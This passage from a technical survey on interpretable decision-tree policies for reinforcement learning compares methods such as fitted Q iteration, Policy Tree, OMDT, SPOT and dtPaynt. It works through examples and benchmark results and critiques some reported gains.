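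The comparison is strong evidence that splitting to improve the policy works better than splitting to fit the values on this task. It supports little beyond that, because Roth and colleagues say preliminary experiments in other domains behaved the same way but give no numbers, and they didn't compare CQI with a neural network or a distilled tree.

### Fitted Q iteration: many trees and no readable policy

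Trees can be very useful in reinforcement learning without producing a policy anyone can read. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, learn from a fixed collection of transitions. Their algorithm, fitted Q iteration, repeatedly solves an ordinary prediction problem. In round N, each transition from state x with action u to next state x′ gets the target

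$$r + \gamma \max_{u'} \hat{Q}_{N-1}(x', u')$$

and a regression method learns to predict this target from x and u. The first estimate, Q̂₀, is 0 everywhere, so round one learns the immediate reward, round two the best return over two steps, and so on. The policy picks the action with the highest predicted value.

When trees are the regression method, averaging many of them works much better than using one. In one task, a car has to get up a hill, and the optimal policy scores 0.36 on average over a set of starting points. With data from 1,000 episodes of random driving, using a single pruned CART tree for each action scored 0.23. Tree bagging, which grows each tree on a random resample of the data and averages the predictions, scored 0.30 with 50 trees per action. To work out one bagging decision by hand, a person would have to trace the state through 100 trees, average the 50 predictions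 for each of the two actions and compare the averages.

Saulières classifies this work under inherently understandable decision trees, but at most the individual trees are understandable, and none of them chooses an action alone. Getting a readable policy would require another step, such as distilling the ensemble into a simpler policy.

Another of their tasks shows that a policy may need little of the detail in a value function. The agent pushes a point left or right along a line from 0 to 10, and the point's movement is partly random. Leaving on the right earns 100, leaving on the left earns 50, and the discount factor γ is 0.75. The policy learned from 300 episodes pushes left below 2.7 and right above it, which is a tree with one test. The value estimates behind it are constant between many steps. Replacing the single pruned tree with the best ensemble cut the error in these estimates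 from 1.96 to 0.60, measured by how far they were from satisfying the equation that defines Q-values, but the scores of the resulting policies differed by no more than 1%.

Unlike U-Tree and CQI, fitted Q iteration can rebuild its trees from scratch in every round, so a bad split in one round need not carry over to the next. However, Ernst and colleagues can guarantee that the estimates converge only if the structure of the trees stays the same from round to round. *Tree-Based On-Line Reinforcement Learning* adds that building or updating a whole ensemble in each round limits the method to fixed datasets.

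### Policy Tree: let the gradient choose the split

Das Gupta and colleagues chose splits using the gradient of the expected return instead of Q-values. In their Policy Tree algorithm, the internal nodes test yes-or-no features, and each leaf contains a small policy that turns weighted sums of all the features into action probabilities. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so an ordinary policy-gradient method can train the weights.

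Training alternates between two phases. For 49,000 episodes, the algorithm improves the weights in the leaves without changing the tests. For the next 1,000 episodes, it holds the policy fixed and evaluates every possible split of every leaf. Both children in a candidate split start with copies of the parent's weights, so the split doesn't change how the agent behaves. But each child now has its own gradient, and the algorithm makes the split with the largest total gradient.

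For example, suppose a leaf has a single weight. Raising the weight would increase the return at a rate of 0.3 in states where some feature is on, and reduce the return at the same rate in states where the feature is off. The leaf's overall gradient is 0, so training has stopped. Splitting on the feature gives two weights with gradients of 0.3 and −0.3, whose absolute values sum to 0.6, so both can start to improve. Splitting on a feature that doesn't separate opposing effects leaves both gradients near 0. The method never uses gradients to move thresholds, so it avoids the flat slopes and sudden jumps of hard thresholds.

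Das Gupta and colleagues tested this on four small arcade-style games, with ten runs of 500,000 episodes for each algorithm. Policy Tree significantly outperformed the same kind of policy without a tree in all four games. Trees with randomly chosen splits had just as many extra weights but did no better than the policy without a tree, so the improvement came from where the algorithm split. In 80% of the runs on a game where the player can kill monsters only while wearing a power suit, the first split was on whether the player was wearing one.

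That top-level test is easy to understand, but each leaf contains a weight for every combination of feature and action, and Roth and colleagues point out that the result is not directly interpretable. The algorithm is an early direct method that trains and grows the tree to increase return, but it was designed for performance.

### Splits that stay

CQI and Policy Tree can add tests but can't remove or change them. Vos and Verwer (2024) criticize both for this, because a tree that can't revise its structure has difficulty recovering from a mistake. Roth and colleagues describe CQI as strictly additive and suggest rebalancing the tree as future work. Das Gupta and colleagues leave pruning Policy Tree to future work, and note that a useless split slows learning by dividing the data between two leaves.

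The mistakes are most likely at the top of the tree, where they do the most damage. The algorithm chooses the root test first, and CQI may do so while the agent is still moving largely at random. The states the agent visits then can be very different from those the finished tree will visit. Every later test has to work within the division the root made, and if the tree is limited to three tests, a useless root test wastes a third of them.

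CQI also looks only one split ahead, so it fails on the same two-switch pattern as CART. If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0, both actions are worth 0.5 before a split on either switch and 0.5 on each side after it. CQI therefore gives the split a value of 0, although a second layer of splits would double the return. CQI can learn the pattern only if noise triggers a split on one of the switches.

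U-Tree partly solves this with its fringe, which can be more than one level deep and so can find features that are useful only in combination. However, the number of candidate tests grows quickly with depth. With ten yes-or-no inputs, a leaf has 10 possible tests at the first level and 180 more at the second. Even with a deeper fringe, U-Tree looks for combinations that predict returns, whether or not they change the best action.

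Later direct methods deal with early commitment to splits in different ways. Iterative Bounding MDPs, a successor to U-Tree, treat each test as an action whose value the agent learns from reward. Vos and Verwer's 2024 method refits the whole tree in each round.

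## Can the best tree of a given size be computed exactly?

A method that compares every tree of the permitted size can't get stuck with a bad root test. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the goal of such a method with a robot in a slippery maze. The best unrestricted policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and a tree needs depth 4 to represent it. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. Many people would accept the extra half step for a tree with at most three tests, but the method first has to find that tree and rule out all the others of depth 2.

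### Why the problem is hard

Finding the best tree policy is hard even when the agent makes only one decision. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* by turning classification into a control problem. Each example in a labelled dataset becomes a state, and each label becomes an action. An episode starts in a random example and lasts one step, with a penalty of 1 if the action doesn't match the label. A tree's expected penalty is then its error rate, so an algorithm that always finds the best tree policy also finds the best classification tree. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

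When the agent makes only one decision, the only hard part is choosing the tests. Once the tests are fixed, the best action in each leaf is the one with the lowest total cost over the states in that leaf, so we can choose each leaf's action separately. We can't do this when the agent acts more than once.

*Interpretable Optimal Stopping* (Ciocan and Mišić, 2018) studies tasks in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or wait for a better one. Suppose a trader can cash in an option once, and two price histories are equally likely. A tree sorts each day into leaf A, B or C. The first history passes through A, where cashing in pays 4, and ends in B, where it pays 10. The second passes through B, where cashing in pays 1, and ends in C, where it pays 12.

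If we judge each leaf separately and assume perfect play afterwards, the trader should wait in A, because she can get 10 later. She should also wait in B, because stopping there pays 10 + 1 = 11 over the two histories and waiting pays 0 + 12 = 12. But a trader who waits in both A and B earns nothing in the first history, so she averages 6. The best choice is to stop in A, wait in B and stop in C, which averages 8. Stopping in A is right only because she waits in B, and she waits in B only because of the second history.

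Ciocan and Mišić prove that choosing the leaf actions in such tasks is NP-hard even when all the tests are given. Choosing only the inputs to test, or only the thresholds, is NP-hard too.

The result about leaf actions applies only when the number of leaves grows with the problem. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them "stop" or "wait", and a computer can try them all. If the tree's shape is fixed, even the number of complete trees grows only polynomially with the data, but the polynomial is very large. For seven tests, ten inputs and 1,000 histories of 50 days, Ciocan and Mišić's formula allows about 2 × 10⁴² combinations. Limiting the tree's size therefore removes the theoretical obstacle, but trying every tree is still impractical.

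### Working backwards, one tree per step

Without a size limit, an MDP with a modest number of states is easy to solve by dynamic programming. The algorithm starts at the last step, picks the best action in each state, records the resulting value of each state, and moves back one step. This works because the choice in one state never restricts the choice in another, but in a tree all the states in a leaf must share an action.

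Grand-Clément and colleagues work out how this affects policies that use a separate tree at each step. Suppose one leaf covers two states. Action 1 costs 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, and action 2 costs 10 in the first and 0 in the second. Action 1 is best if every episode starts in the first state, and action 2 is best if every episode starts in the second. The best tree therefore depends on where episodes start, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state.

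The best policy may even need memory. Suppose the agent starts one step earlier, in state P or Q with equal probability. From P it moves to the first state with probability 0.9, and from Q it moves to the second with probability 0.9. Otherwise it moves to a third state in the same leaf, where neither action carries a penalty. An agent that remembers where it started always picks the right action and avoids any penalty. An agent that sees only the leaf gets a penalty of 10 in 45% of episodes, whichever action the leaf holds, for an average of 4.5.

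Policies with a memory are impractical, so Grand-Clément and colleagues look for good trees without one:

1. For the last step, fit a tree that minimises the immediate cost, summed over all states.
2. Calculate what each state costs when that tree acts.
3. Move back one step and fit a tree to the immediate cost plus the expected cost of what follows, given the trees already chosen. Repeat until the first step.

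Any classification-tree method, such as CART, can fit the trees. Distillation uses an expert's Q-values, which assume that the expert acts afterward, whereas this algorithm's costs assume that the later trees do. At the fork between the narrow cliff road and the safe one, the costs would already reflect that the later trees fall off the narrow road, so the algorithm would take the safe one.

The algorithm has no such information about earlier steps. When it fits the tree for step 5, it hasn't yet chosen the trees for steps 1 to 4, which determine the states the agent will reach, so it counts every state equally. Suppose a leaf covers three states, and action 1 is right in one of them and action 2 in the other two. The algorithm picks action 2, even if the agent only ever reaches the state where action 1 is right. It can therefore waste leaves on states the agent never visits, as VIPER did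 on the 12×12 frozen lake. Grand-Clément and colleagues present the algorithm as a heuristic and prove no guarantee for it.

The format also suits only short tasks, because it needs a separate tree for each decision point. Ventilator triage, where it was used, has three. On the ten-position road, the format would give ten trees with no tests, which amount to a list of ten lanes.

### The whole problem as one linear program

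Future rewards depend on later choices and state visits depend on earlier ones, so an exact method has to make all the choices at once. Vos and Verwer do this in their 2023 method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees). They start from a known linear programming method for solving MDPs, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints.

The variables are the occupancies. For each state s and action a, $x_{s,a}$ is the discounted number of times that the agent takes a in s. The program is

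$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a} \;\text{ for every } s$$

where R(s,a) is the expected reward, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a) is the probability of moving from s′ to s. The constraint balances the books. The agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives there, with arrivals discounted by γ.

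On the robot's floor, with γ = 0.9, the robot moves up from (0,0) with occupancy 1. It then moves right from (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1) with occupancies 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and up from (3,1) with occupancy 0.656. Only the last move earns a reward, which is 1, so the total is 0.656, the return calculated earlier.

Another standard linear program for MDPs uses the values of the states as its variables. It has the same optimum but no variables for the policy's actions, so Vos and Verwer could not easily have used it to require that the policy be a tree.

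### Attaching the tree

OMDT adds four sets of variables that may only be 0 or 1:

- $b_{m,j,k}$ is 1 if node m compares input j with its k-th possible threshold. Each node has exactly one test.
- $d_{s,m}$ is 1 if state s takes the "no" branch at node m and 0 if it takes the "yes" branch.
- $c_{t,a}$ is 1 if leaf t holds action a. Each leaf holds exactly one action.
- $\pi_{s,a}$ is 1 if the tree takes action a in state s. Each state has exactly one action.

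Before solving, OMDT tabulates the result of every possible test on each state. Each $d_{s,m}$ is then a sum over this table in which only the chosen test counts. The table can hold the answers to any yes-or-no question about a state, so the method isn't restricted to axis-aligned tests, but someone has to list the candidate questions in advance.

The next constraint makes the policy obey the tree. For every state s, leaf t and action a,

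$$\sum_{m \in Y(t)} (1 - d_{s,m}) + \sum_{m \in N(t)} d_{s,m} + c_{t,a} - n_t \;\le\; \pi_{s,a}$$

Here Y(t) contains the nodes where the path to leaf t takes the "yes" branch, N(t) contains those where it takes the "no" branch, and $n_t$ is the number of nodes on the path. The left side equals 1 only if the state follows this path and the leaf holds action a. Otherwise it is 0 or less, and the constraint has no effect.

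The robot reaches its "go right" leaf when the answer is no at the root and yes at the second test. Both hold at tile (2,1), so the left side for "right" is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and $\pi$ must be 1. At tile (3,1) the answer to the second test is no, so the left side is 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the leaf does not constrain $\pi$ there.

The last constraint connects the policy to the occupancies:

$$x_{s,a} \le M\,\pi_{s,a}$$

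If the tree doesn't take action a in state s, $x_{s,a}$ must be 0, so that the action adds no reward to the objective. If the tree does take it, the constraint should have no effect, so M must be at least as large as any possible occupancy. Summing the balance constraint over all states gives X = 1 + γX for the total occupancy X, so X = 1/(1 − γ). No single occupancy can exceed this total, and an agent that starts in a state it can never leave reaches it. M is therefore 10 for the robot and 100 in Vos and Verwer's experiments, which all use γ = 0.99.

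The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it, and Vos and Verwer used the solver Gurobi.

### How a solver proves that no better tree exists

Solvers for these programs use branch and bound. They first let the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the program easy to solve. Every real tree is still allowed, so the optimum of this relaxed program is an upper bound on the return of any tree. The solver then picks a variable, creates one subproblem where it is 0 and one where it is 1, and computes a bound for each. It discards any subproblem whose bound is no better than the return of the best tree found so far. When that return equals the highest remaining bound, the tree is proven optimal. Vos and Verwer accept a relative difference below 0.01%. If the user stops the solver earlier,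 it still returns its best tree and a limit on how much better any other tree could be.

The bound starts out weak. In the robot's relaxed program, every leaf can hold a quarter of each of the four actions, so every $\pi_{s,a}$ can be 0.25. Each occupancy can then be as large as 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, and the optimal path never needs one above 1. The best unrestricted policy is therefore feasible in the relaxed program whatever tests are in the tree, and the first bound equals the unrestricted optimum. Solvers have other ways to tighten this bound, but most of the reduction comes from branching.

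This suggests that proofs should come quickly when some small tree matches the unrestricted optimum, because the bound then needs no tightening. The results fit this pattern. OMDT proved its depth-3 tree optimal on seven of 13 tasks, and on five of those the tree had a normalised return of 1.00. The other two were the tasks with the fewest states. A deeper tree can be quicker to prove optimal than a shallower one. In a task about ordering stock for a shop, the proof took 6,597 seconds at depth 2 and 2,533 at depth 3.

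### From 328 variables to 61,239

A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves, which makes it possible to count the program's variables:

| | Frozen lake, 4×4 | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| States | 16 | 2,424 |
| Actions | 4 | 9 |
| Path variables $d$ (states × 7) | 112 | 16,968 |
| Policy variables $\pi$ (states × actions) | 64 | 21,816 |
| Occupancies $x$ (states × actions) | 64 | 21,816 |
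| Leaf actions $c$ (8 × actions) | 32 | 72 |
| Tests $b$ | 56 | 567 |
| **Total variables** | **328** | **61,239** |
| **Constraints** | **735** | **218,175** |
| Outcome at depth 3 | proof in 2 seconds | no proof in 2 hours |

The 56 test variables are consistent with eight candidate tests per node, one for each of the four rows and four columns. Most of the constraints make the policy follow the tree. There is one of these for each combination of state, action and leaf, so the small lake has 16 × 4 × 8 = 512.

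Only the tests and leaf actions are real choices, because they determine all the other variables. Tic-tac-toe has 639 variables for these choices, about seven times as many as the small lake's 88. But its whole program is nearly 190 times as large as the lake's, and the solver has to work through a program of that size to compute each bound.

In tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moves at random, the solver's depth-2 tree scored 0.61, but its depth-3 tree scored 0.43 after two hours. A depth-3 tree can reproduce any depth-2 tree, so the score dropped only because the search was far from finished. In 21 seconds, VIPER produced a tree that scored 0.80.

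### Thirteen tasks at depth 3

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on all 13 tasks. The expert that VIPER copied was again the exact optimal policy, so poor training can't explain any shortfall. They repeated each experiment three times. These are the average normalised returns:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours | Time to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 315 s |
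| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 408 s |
| Frozen lake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2 s |
| Frozen lake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 98 s |
| Frozen lake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 | none |
| Stock ordering | 101 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 2,533 s |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | none |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.58 | none |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.70 | none |
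| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 | none |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 | none |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1,219 s |
| Two-switch pattern | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 s |

After two hours, OMDT was better on eight tasks, level on three and worse on two. Vos and Verwer count the ties as wins and report 11 out of 13. Some of the differences mean little. The wins on the traffic lights and the first computer network are 0.02 and 0.04, and the loss on the second network is 0.01. OMDT leads by 0.13 on the tree-shaped network, but its score there has a standard error of 0.09. The gaps on the two-switch pattern, the tiger task and the 12×12 and 4×4 lakes are far too large to be noise.

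OMDT also needs the full two hours. After five minutes it was better than VIPER on five tasks, equal on one and worse on seven. VIPER was slow too, taking more than half an hour on eight of the tasks, mostly to evaluate trees in simulation.

Knowing the provably best tree of a given size makes it possible to explain why another small tree falls short. On the 4×4 lake, VIPER's tree loses 0.33 compared with the unrestricted optimum. The best depth-3 tree loses 0.04, so the size limit accounts for 0.04 of VIPER's loss and the imitation gap for the other 0.29. Without the exact solution, a user who saw VIPER score 0.67 could reasonably have concluded that the lake was too complicated for a tree with seven tests.

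OMDT's trees scored at least 0.92 on eight tasks, and Vos and Verwer conclude that small environments involve no trade-off between performance and interpretability. The other five tasks don't support such a broad claim. OMDT's trees scored between 0.43 and 0.70 on them and were not proved optimal, so a good depth-3 tree might exist that OMDT didn't find, or the size limit might substantially reduce performance.

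### What limits the method

VIPER can work from a simulator, whereas OMDT needs the whole model. Stopping problems don't need the whole model because waiting doesn't affect future prices, so the same recorded histories can score every candidate tree. Ciocan and Mišić prove that, for any fixed depth and under mild assumptions, the best tree on a sample of histories approaches the true best as the sample grows. In most control tasks, the agent's actions change what happens next, so each tree needs its own histories.

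The method also needs a list of all the states. In the computer-network tasks, the agent decides which machine to reboot, and each machine is either running or crashed. Eight machines have 2⁸ = 256 states, and each additional machine doubles the number. When Andriushchenko and colleagues reran OMDT with a 20-minute limit, it kept up with their newer solver on the smaller tasks but fell well behind on most of the larger ones.

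The user has to choose the depth, and each additional level doubles the number of leaves and their constraints. For small tasks, the user can solve for several depths and compare the results. On the 4×4 lake, the best trees of depths 1 to 4 score 0.19, 0.67, 0.96 and 1.00, all proven optimal, so the fourth level gains little. In blackjack, depth 2 already reaches 1.00. The program maximizes only return, so a depth-3 solution for blackjack may contain tests that don't improve it.

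OMDT's proofs cover only trees in which each leaf always takes the same action, which can be a serious restriction. In the task where a tiger chases an antelope, the best one-test tree has a proven score of −0.36, which is worse than moving at random. Suppose an agent whose tree has no tests starts at either end of a three-cell corridor and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the middle. If it always goes right, it succeeds from only one end and earns 0.5 on average. If it chooses left or right at random, it earns 0.99 on average at γ = 0.99. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that randomness is never necessary for policies that can use a different tree at each step and remember the past. Andriushchenko and colleagues let a leaf choose at random, so their best tree can never score below 0.

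Finally, a proof of optimality applies only to the modeled task. A tree that is optimal on OMDT's frozen lake may perform poorly on a more slippery lake or from a different starting tile. The proof also doesn't cover states that the tree never reaches. The robot that goes left everywhere in the top row earns the full 0.656, so OMDT could return a tree that acts this way and correctly certify it as optimal. If someone then placed the robot in the top row, it would drive to the left wall and stay there.

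## How far do exact and near-exact methods scale?

The optimization program that OMDT gives its solver grows with the number of states, although the number of choices that define a tree does not. Newer methods search over trees directly and need less computation to handle the states. They can be applied to much larger problems, but on those problems they rarely finish the search needed to prove a tree optimal.

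### SPOT: fix the values, then solve for the tree

In OMDT, every state depends on the others, because the value of an action depends on what the tree does afterwards. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, remove this dependence by working in rounds:

1. Compute V(s), the value of following the current policy from each state s. The first policy is random.
2. Hold these values fixed and find the tree T that maximises

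$$\sum_s w(s)\left[R(s,T(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,T(s))\,V(s')\right]$$

3. Make T the current policy and return to step 1.

SPOT outputs the tree with the highest return from any round. In the theory, the weight w(s) is the occupancy of s under the current policy.

The part in brackets is a Q-value that assumes the current policy acts afterwards, whereas VIPER's Q-values assume the expert does. This difference is enough to solve the road with the junction, where distillation picked the wrong tree. A random driver loses about 23 on the old road, so continuing looks bad from the first round. With all weights equal to 1, the best tree that continues scores −10 for its choices on the old road and −23 at the junction, for a total of −33. The best tree that exits scores −15 on the old road and 5 at the junction, for a total of −10, so SPOT chooses the tree that exits.

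Once V is fixed, a state's term depends only on the leaf it reaches and the action there. SPOT therefore uses a branch and bound search that branches only on the tree's tests and leaf actions. To bound a set of trees, it lets each state use a different tree from the set. The solver then only has to check the leaves each state could still reach, and it can divide this work among several processors. If all the leaves a state could still reach hold the same action, the solver can fix that state's term for the rest of the branch.

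SPOT's search was much faster than the solver Gurobi. On a 4,093-state model of a FireWire network protocol, Gurobi took 11,528 seconds to find the best tree for one round, while SPOT took 16 seconds on ten processor cores. On a 7,958-state model of a network whose stations share one channel, SPOT took 43 seconds, and Gurobi hadn't finished after 14,800 seconds. Neither finished on tic-tac-toe or the tiger-and-antelope task.

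### What SPOT guarantees

Xiong and colleagues prove that the search in step 2, given enough time, finds the best tree for the fixed values. They also state that the rounds converge to the optimum if a tree of the permitted size can represent an optimal policy and all the weights are positive. They prove nothing about the rounds when the size limit lowers the achievable return, which is where imitation does worst.

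The convergence result also requires more than its stated condition. Its proof assumes that each round is ordinary policy improvement, in which every state switches to its best action under the current values. A tree that can represent the optimal policy may be unable to make all the switches needed to reach it.

Suppose an agent starts in one of ten rooms and its tree has no tests, so it must take the same action everywhere. In a room, action B gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode, while action A gives no reward and leads to a hall. In the hall, A gives a reward of 5, B gives none, and both end the episode. Always taking A yields a total reward of 5 from every room, and no policy does better.

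The hall is worth 2.5 under SPOT's random first policy. With all weights equal to 1, "always B" scores 10 × 4 + 0 = 40 and "always A" scores 10 × 2.5 + 5 = 30, so SPOT picks B. The hall is then worth 0, which lowers the score of "always A" to 5, and SPOT picks B in every later round.

Occupancy weights would have prevented this. The random policy visits the hall in half of all episodes and each room in a tenth of them, so with these weights "always A" scores 5 and "always B" scores 4. But in their main experiments, Xiong and colleagues set all the weights to 1 for simplicity. They also mix random actions into the policy when they compute its values, which can help the search escape such traps but doesn't guarantee that it will.

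Two other settings weaken the guarantee for each round. About half of the tree's parameters stay frozen in a round, so the result is at best the optimal tree among those with the same frozen parameters. Each round also stops after five minutes. On the tiger task and tic-tac-toe, the search for a single round hadn't finished after four hours, so the five-minute rounds very probably returned trees that weren't optimal even for the fixed values.

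### A gain of 1201.7%

Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT with OMDT on nine tasks, with trees of depth 3 and an hour for each run. In the warm-started version, SPOT begins from the tree that OMDT finds in five minutes. These are the normalised returns:

| Task | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
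| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Wireless network, small | 2,954 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Wireless network, large | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Shared channel, small | 1,038 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Shared channel, large | 7,958 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.000 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 |

The warm-started version beat OMDT on five tasks, tied on one and lost on three, so Xiong and colleagues' claim that it "consistently outperforms" OMDT is too strong. Only two of the differences are larger than 0.05. It scored 0.59 higher than OMDT on FireWire and 0.16 lower on the tiger task.

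The paper reports the FireWire result as a gain of 1201.7%, which is the rise of 0.589 divided by OMDT's 0.049. The improvement is large, but the percentage is so high because OMDT's tree was barely better than random. On the small shared channel, the reported gain of 506% is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, and the new tree is still about as good as random moves.

SPOT's starting point seems to matter a lot. On FireWire, SPOT reached 0.638 when it started from a five-minute OMDT tree that scored −0.010, but made no progress without that warm start. At depth 4, it reached 0.637 on the same task without a warm start. The table gives one number per run and no estimate of variation, so chance could explain some of the differences. SPOT looks stronger at depth 4, where the version without a warm start beat OMDT on seven of the nine tasks. On the large wireless network, that version scored 0.997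 and OMDT scored 0.377.

The scores differ between studies. On tic-tac-toe, even OMDT's five-minute tree scored far higher in Vos and Verwer's experiments than the −1.01 in this table.

### Discarding whole sets of trees

Andriushchenko and colleagues call their approach deductive synthesis, and their tool dtPaynt. It keeps the dynamics of the task intact and loosens the requirement that the policy be a tree:

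1. Take a set of trees, at first all those of the permitted depth. For each state, list the actions that at least one tree in the set takes there.
2. Solve the MDP with only these actions, ignoring the tree. Every tree in the set is among the policies this allows, so none of them can beat the solution.
3. If the solution is no better than the best tree so far, discard the whole set.
4. Otherwise, use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, to look for a tree in the set that acts like the solution in every state the solution reaches. If there is one, it is the best in the set, so keep it and discard the others.
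5. If there is none, split the set in two and repeat.

This pattern of solving a looser problem and tightening it where the answer is impossible is known as abstraction refinement.

Once dtPaynt has found the one-test tree that earns 9.1 on the original ten-position road, it can discard 12 other trees after solving one ordinary MDP. These trees use lane 2 at every position above a threshold of 1, 2, 3 or 4, so they all drive in lane 2 from position 5 on and hit potholes at positions 5, 7 and 9. Even with perfect driving everywhere else, the return is 7 − 12 = −5.

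The SMT solver also helps dtPaynt choose the split. When no tree fits, the solver returns a small set of conflicting conditions, often only two. On the road, the perfect driver uses lanes 3, 2 and 3 at the first three positions, which no tree with one test can do. dtPaynt then looks for two trees that differ in a single parameter and together cover the conflicting states. One tree might take lane 3 at position 1 and lane 2 afterwards, and the other lane 3 throughout. They differ only in the second leaf, so dtPaynt puts trees with lane 2 in that leaf in one half and trees with lane 3 there in the other.

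There are finitely many trees, so the procedure eventually finds the best one and proves it optimal. In practice it searches trees of depth 0, then depth 1 and so on, because finding good shallow trees lets it discard sets of deeper ones earlier.

dtPaynt is the newer solver that OMDT kept up with only on the smaller tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran both on 21 models at depths 1 to 8, with one processor core per run. OMDT was slightly ahead on two of the ten smaller models, the 12×12 frozen lake and one computer network. On the 11 larger models, which have up to 10,000 states, it wasn't better at any depth. On three of them dtPaynt found trees within 1% of the unrestricted optimum, while OMDT hardly improved on a tree with no tests. Both tools usually ran out of time, so the comparison shows which finds good trees sooner, and most of those trees come without a proof.

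One of those three models is a shared channel with 7,959 states, almost the same size as the one where SPOT's trees scored about 0. The set-ups differ because dtPaynt could use deeper trees and leaves that choose actions at random, but the result suggests that SPOT missed good trees there.

### A million states can need very few decisions

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a tree. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran dtPaynt on models with up to 1.1 million states. On one with a million states, a single leaf was optimal, while dtControl's exact copy of a computed optimal policy had 393,000 nodes. In a model like this, a leaf's action may be unavailable in many states. The agent then picks at random among the available actions, which often doesn't lower the return. Other models are easy because the optimal policy reaches only a small part of the state space,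 or because most states offer just one action. Results were weaker when a model needed a more complicated policy. On a Pac-Man model with 853,000 states, dtPaynt's tree had 6 tests and a normalised return of 0.76, while dtControl's exact copy had 144 tests.

If no shallow tree is good enough, dtPaynt can shrink a large one. It takes a tree from dtControl, picks a subtree, keeps everything outside it fixed and searches for a smaller replacement. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this for a shared-channel model with 1.5 million states, for which dtPaynt alone had found no good small tree. The dtControl tree had depth 19 and 236 tests. They allowed a loss of 1% of the optimal performance. In 30 minutes dtPaynt examined 34 subtrees and replaced 24, which left a tree of depth 6 with 22 tests and a normalised return of 0.99.

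That is a 90% reduction, but the model has only about 1.6 million state-action pairs, so at most around 100,000 of its states offer a choice of action. On a consensus protocol with 23,000 states, running the same procedure for an hour cut the tree from 841 tests to 452, which is still far too many to read.

The local replacements do not guarantee that the final tree is the smallest or the best of its size. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of local replacement into a tool called dtNESt, which passes the tree back and forth between dtControl and dtPaynt.

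*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a maximum loss instead of searching for the best tree. The tool starts from a controller that lists several optimal actions per state, leaves out decisions that hardly affect the result, and grows a tree with the usual greedy splitting. It then computes the tree's exact performance and accepts the tree only if the loss from the starting state is at most ε. In the paper's example, a robot on a slope has to reach a repair site without sliding into obstacles. A tree that copies the controller exactly has 33 nodes, including leaves. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces this to 21 with no loss, and allowing a loss of 0.001 in the probability of success reduces it to 5.

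In the developers' own tests of the new tool, dtPaynt ran out of time on most benchmarks. The new tool's trees were at most half the size of dtNESt's on 23 of 38 benchmarks, even with no loss allowed. With ε = 0.01, nearly half of the benchmarks needed only a single leaf. This is a good result for the tool, but it makes these benchmarks a poor way to check whether a method can find a tree with several well-chosen tests.

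### Searching with only a simulator

All of these tools need the transition probabilities. The algorithm in *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) needs only a deterministic simulator. The user fixes the starting states, a grid of thresholds and a maximum tree size. The algorithm goes through every tree within these limits, smallest first, and returns the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps or, for pole balancing, keeps the pole up for the most steps.

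There are too many trees to run them all. Four inputs with ten thresholds each and two actions give about a million full trees with three tests and 4 × 10¹³ with seven. The algorithm avoids running most of them by using the trace, or record of states, from each run.

Suppose a tree tests whether an input is at least 1, and the smallest value that passed this test during the run was 2.3. A threshold of 2 would have sent every state the same way and produced an identical trace, so the algorithm can skip it and try 3 next. Because it tries thresholds in increasing order, states that failed the test at 1 will also fail at 3, so it only has to store the smallest value that passed each test. If no state passed, it can skip all the higher thresholds for that input. It also stops a run as soon as the tree can't beat the best one so far.

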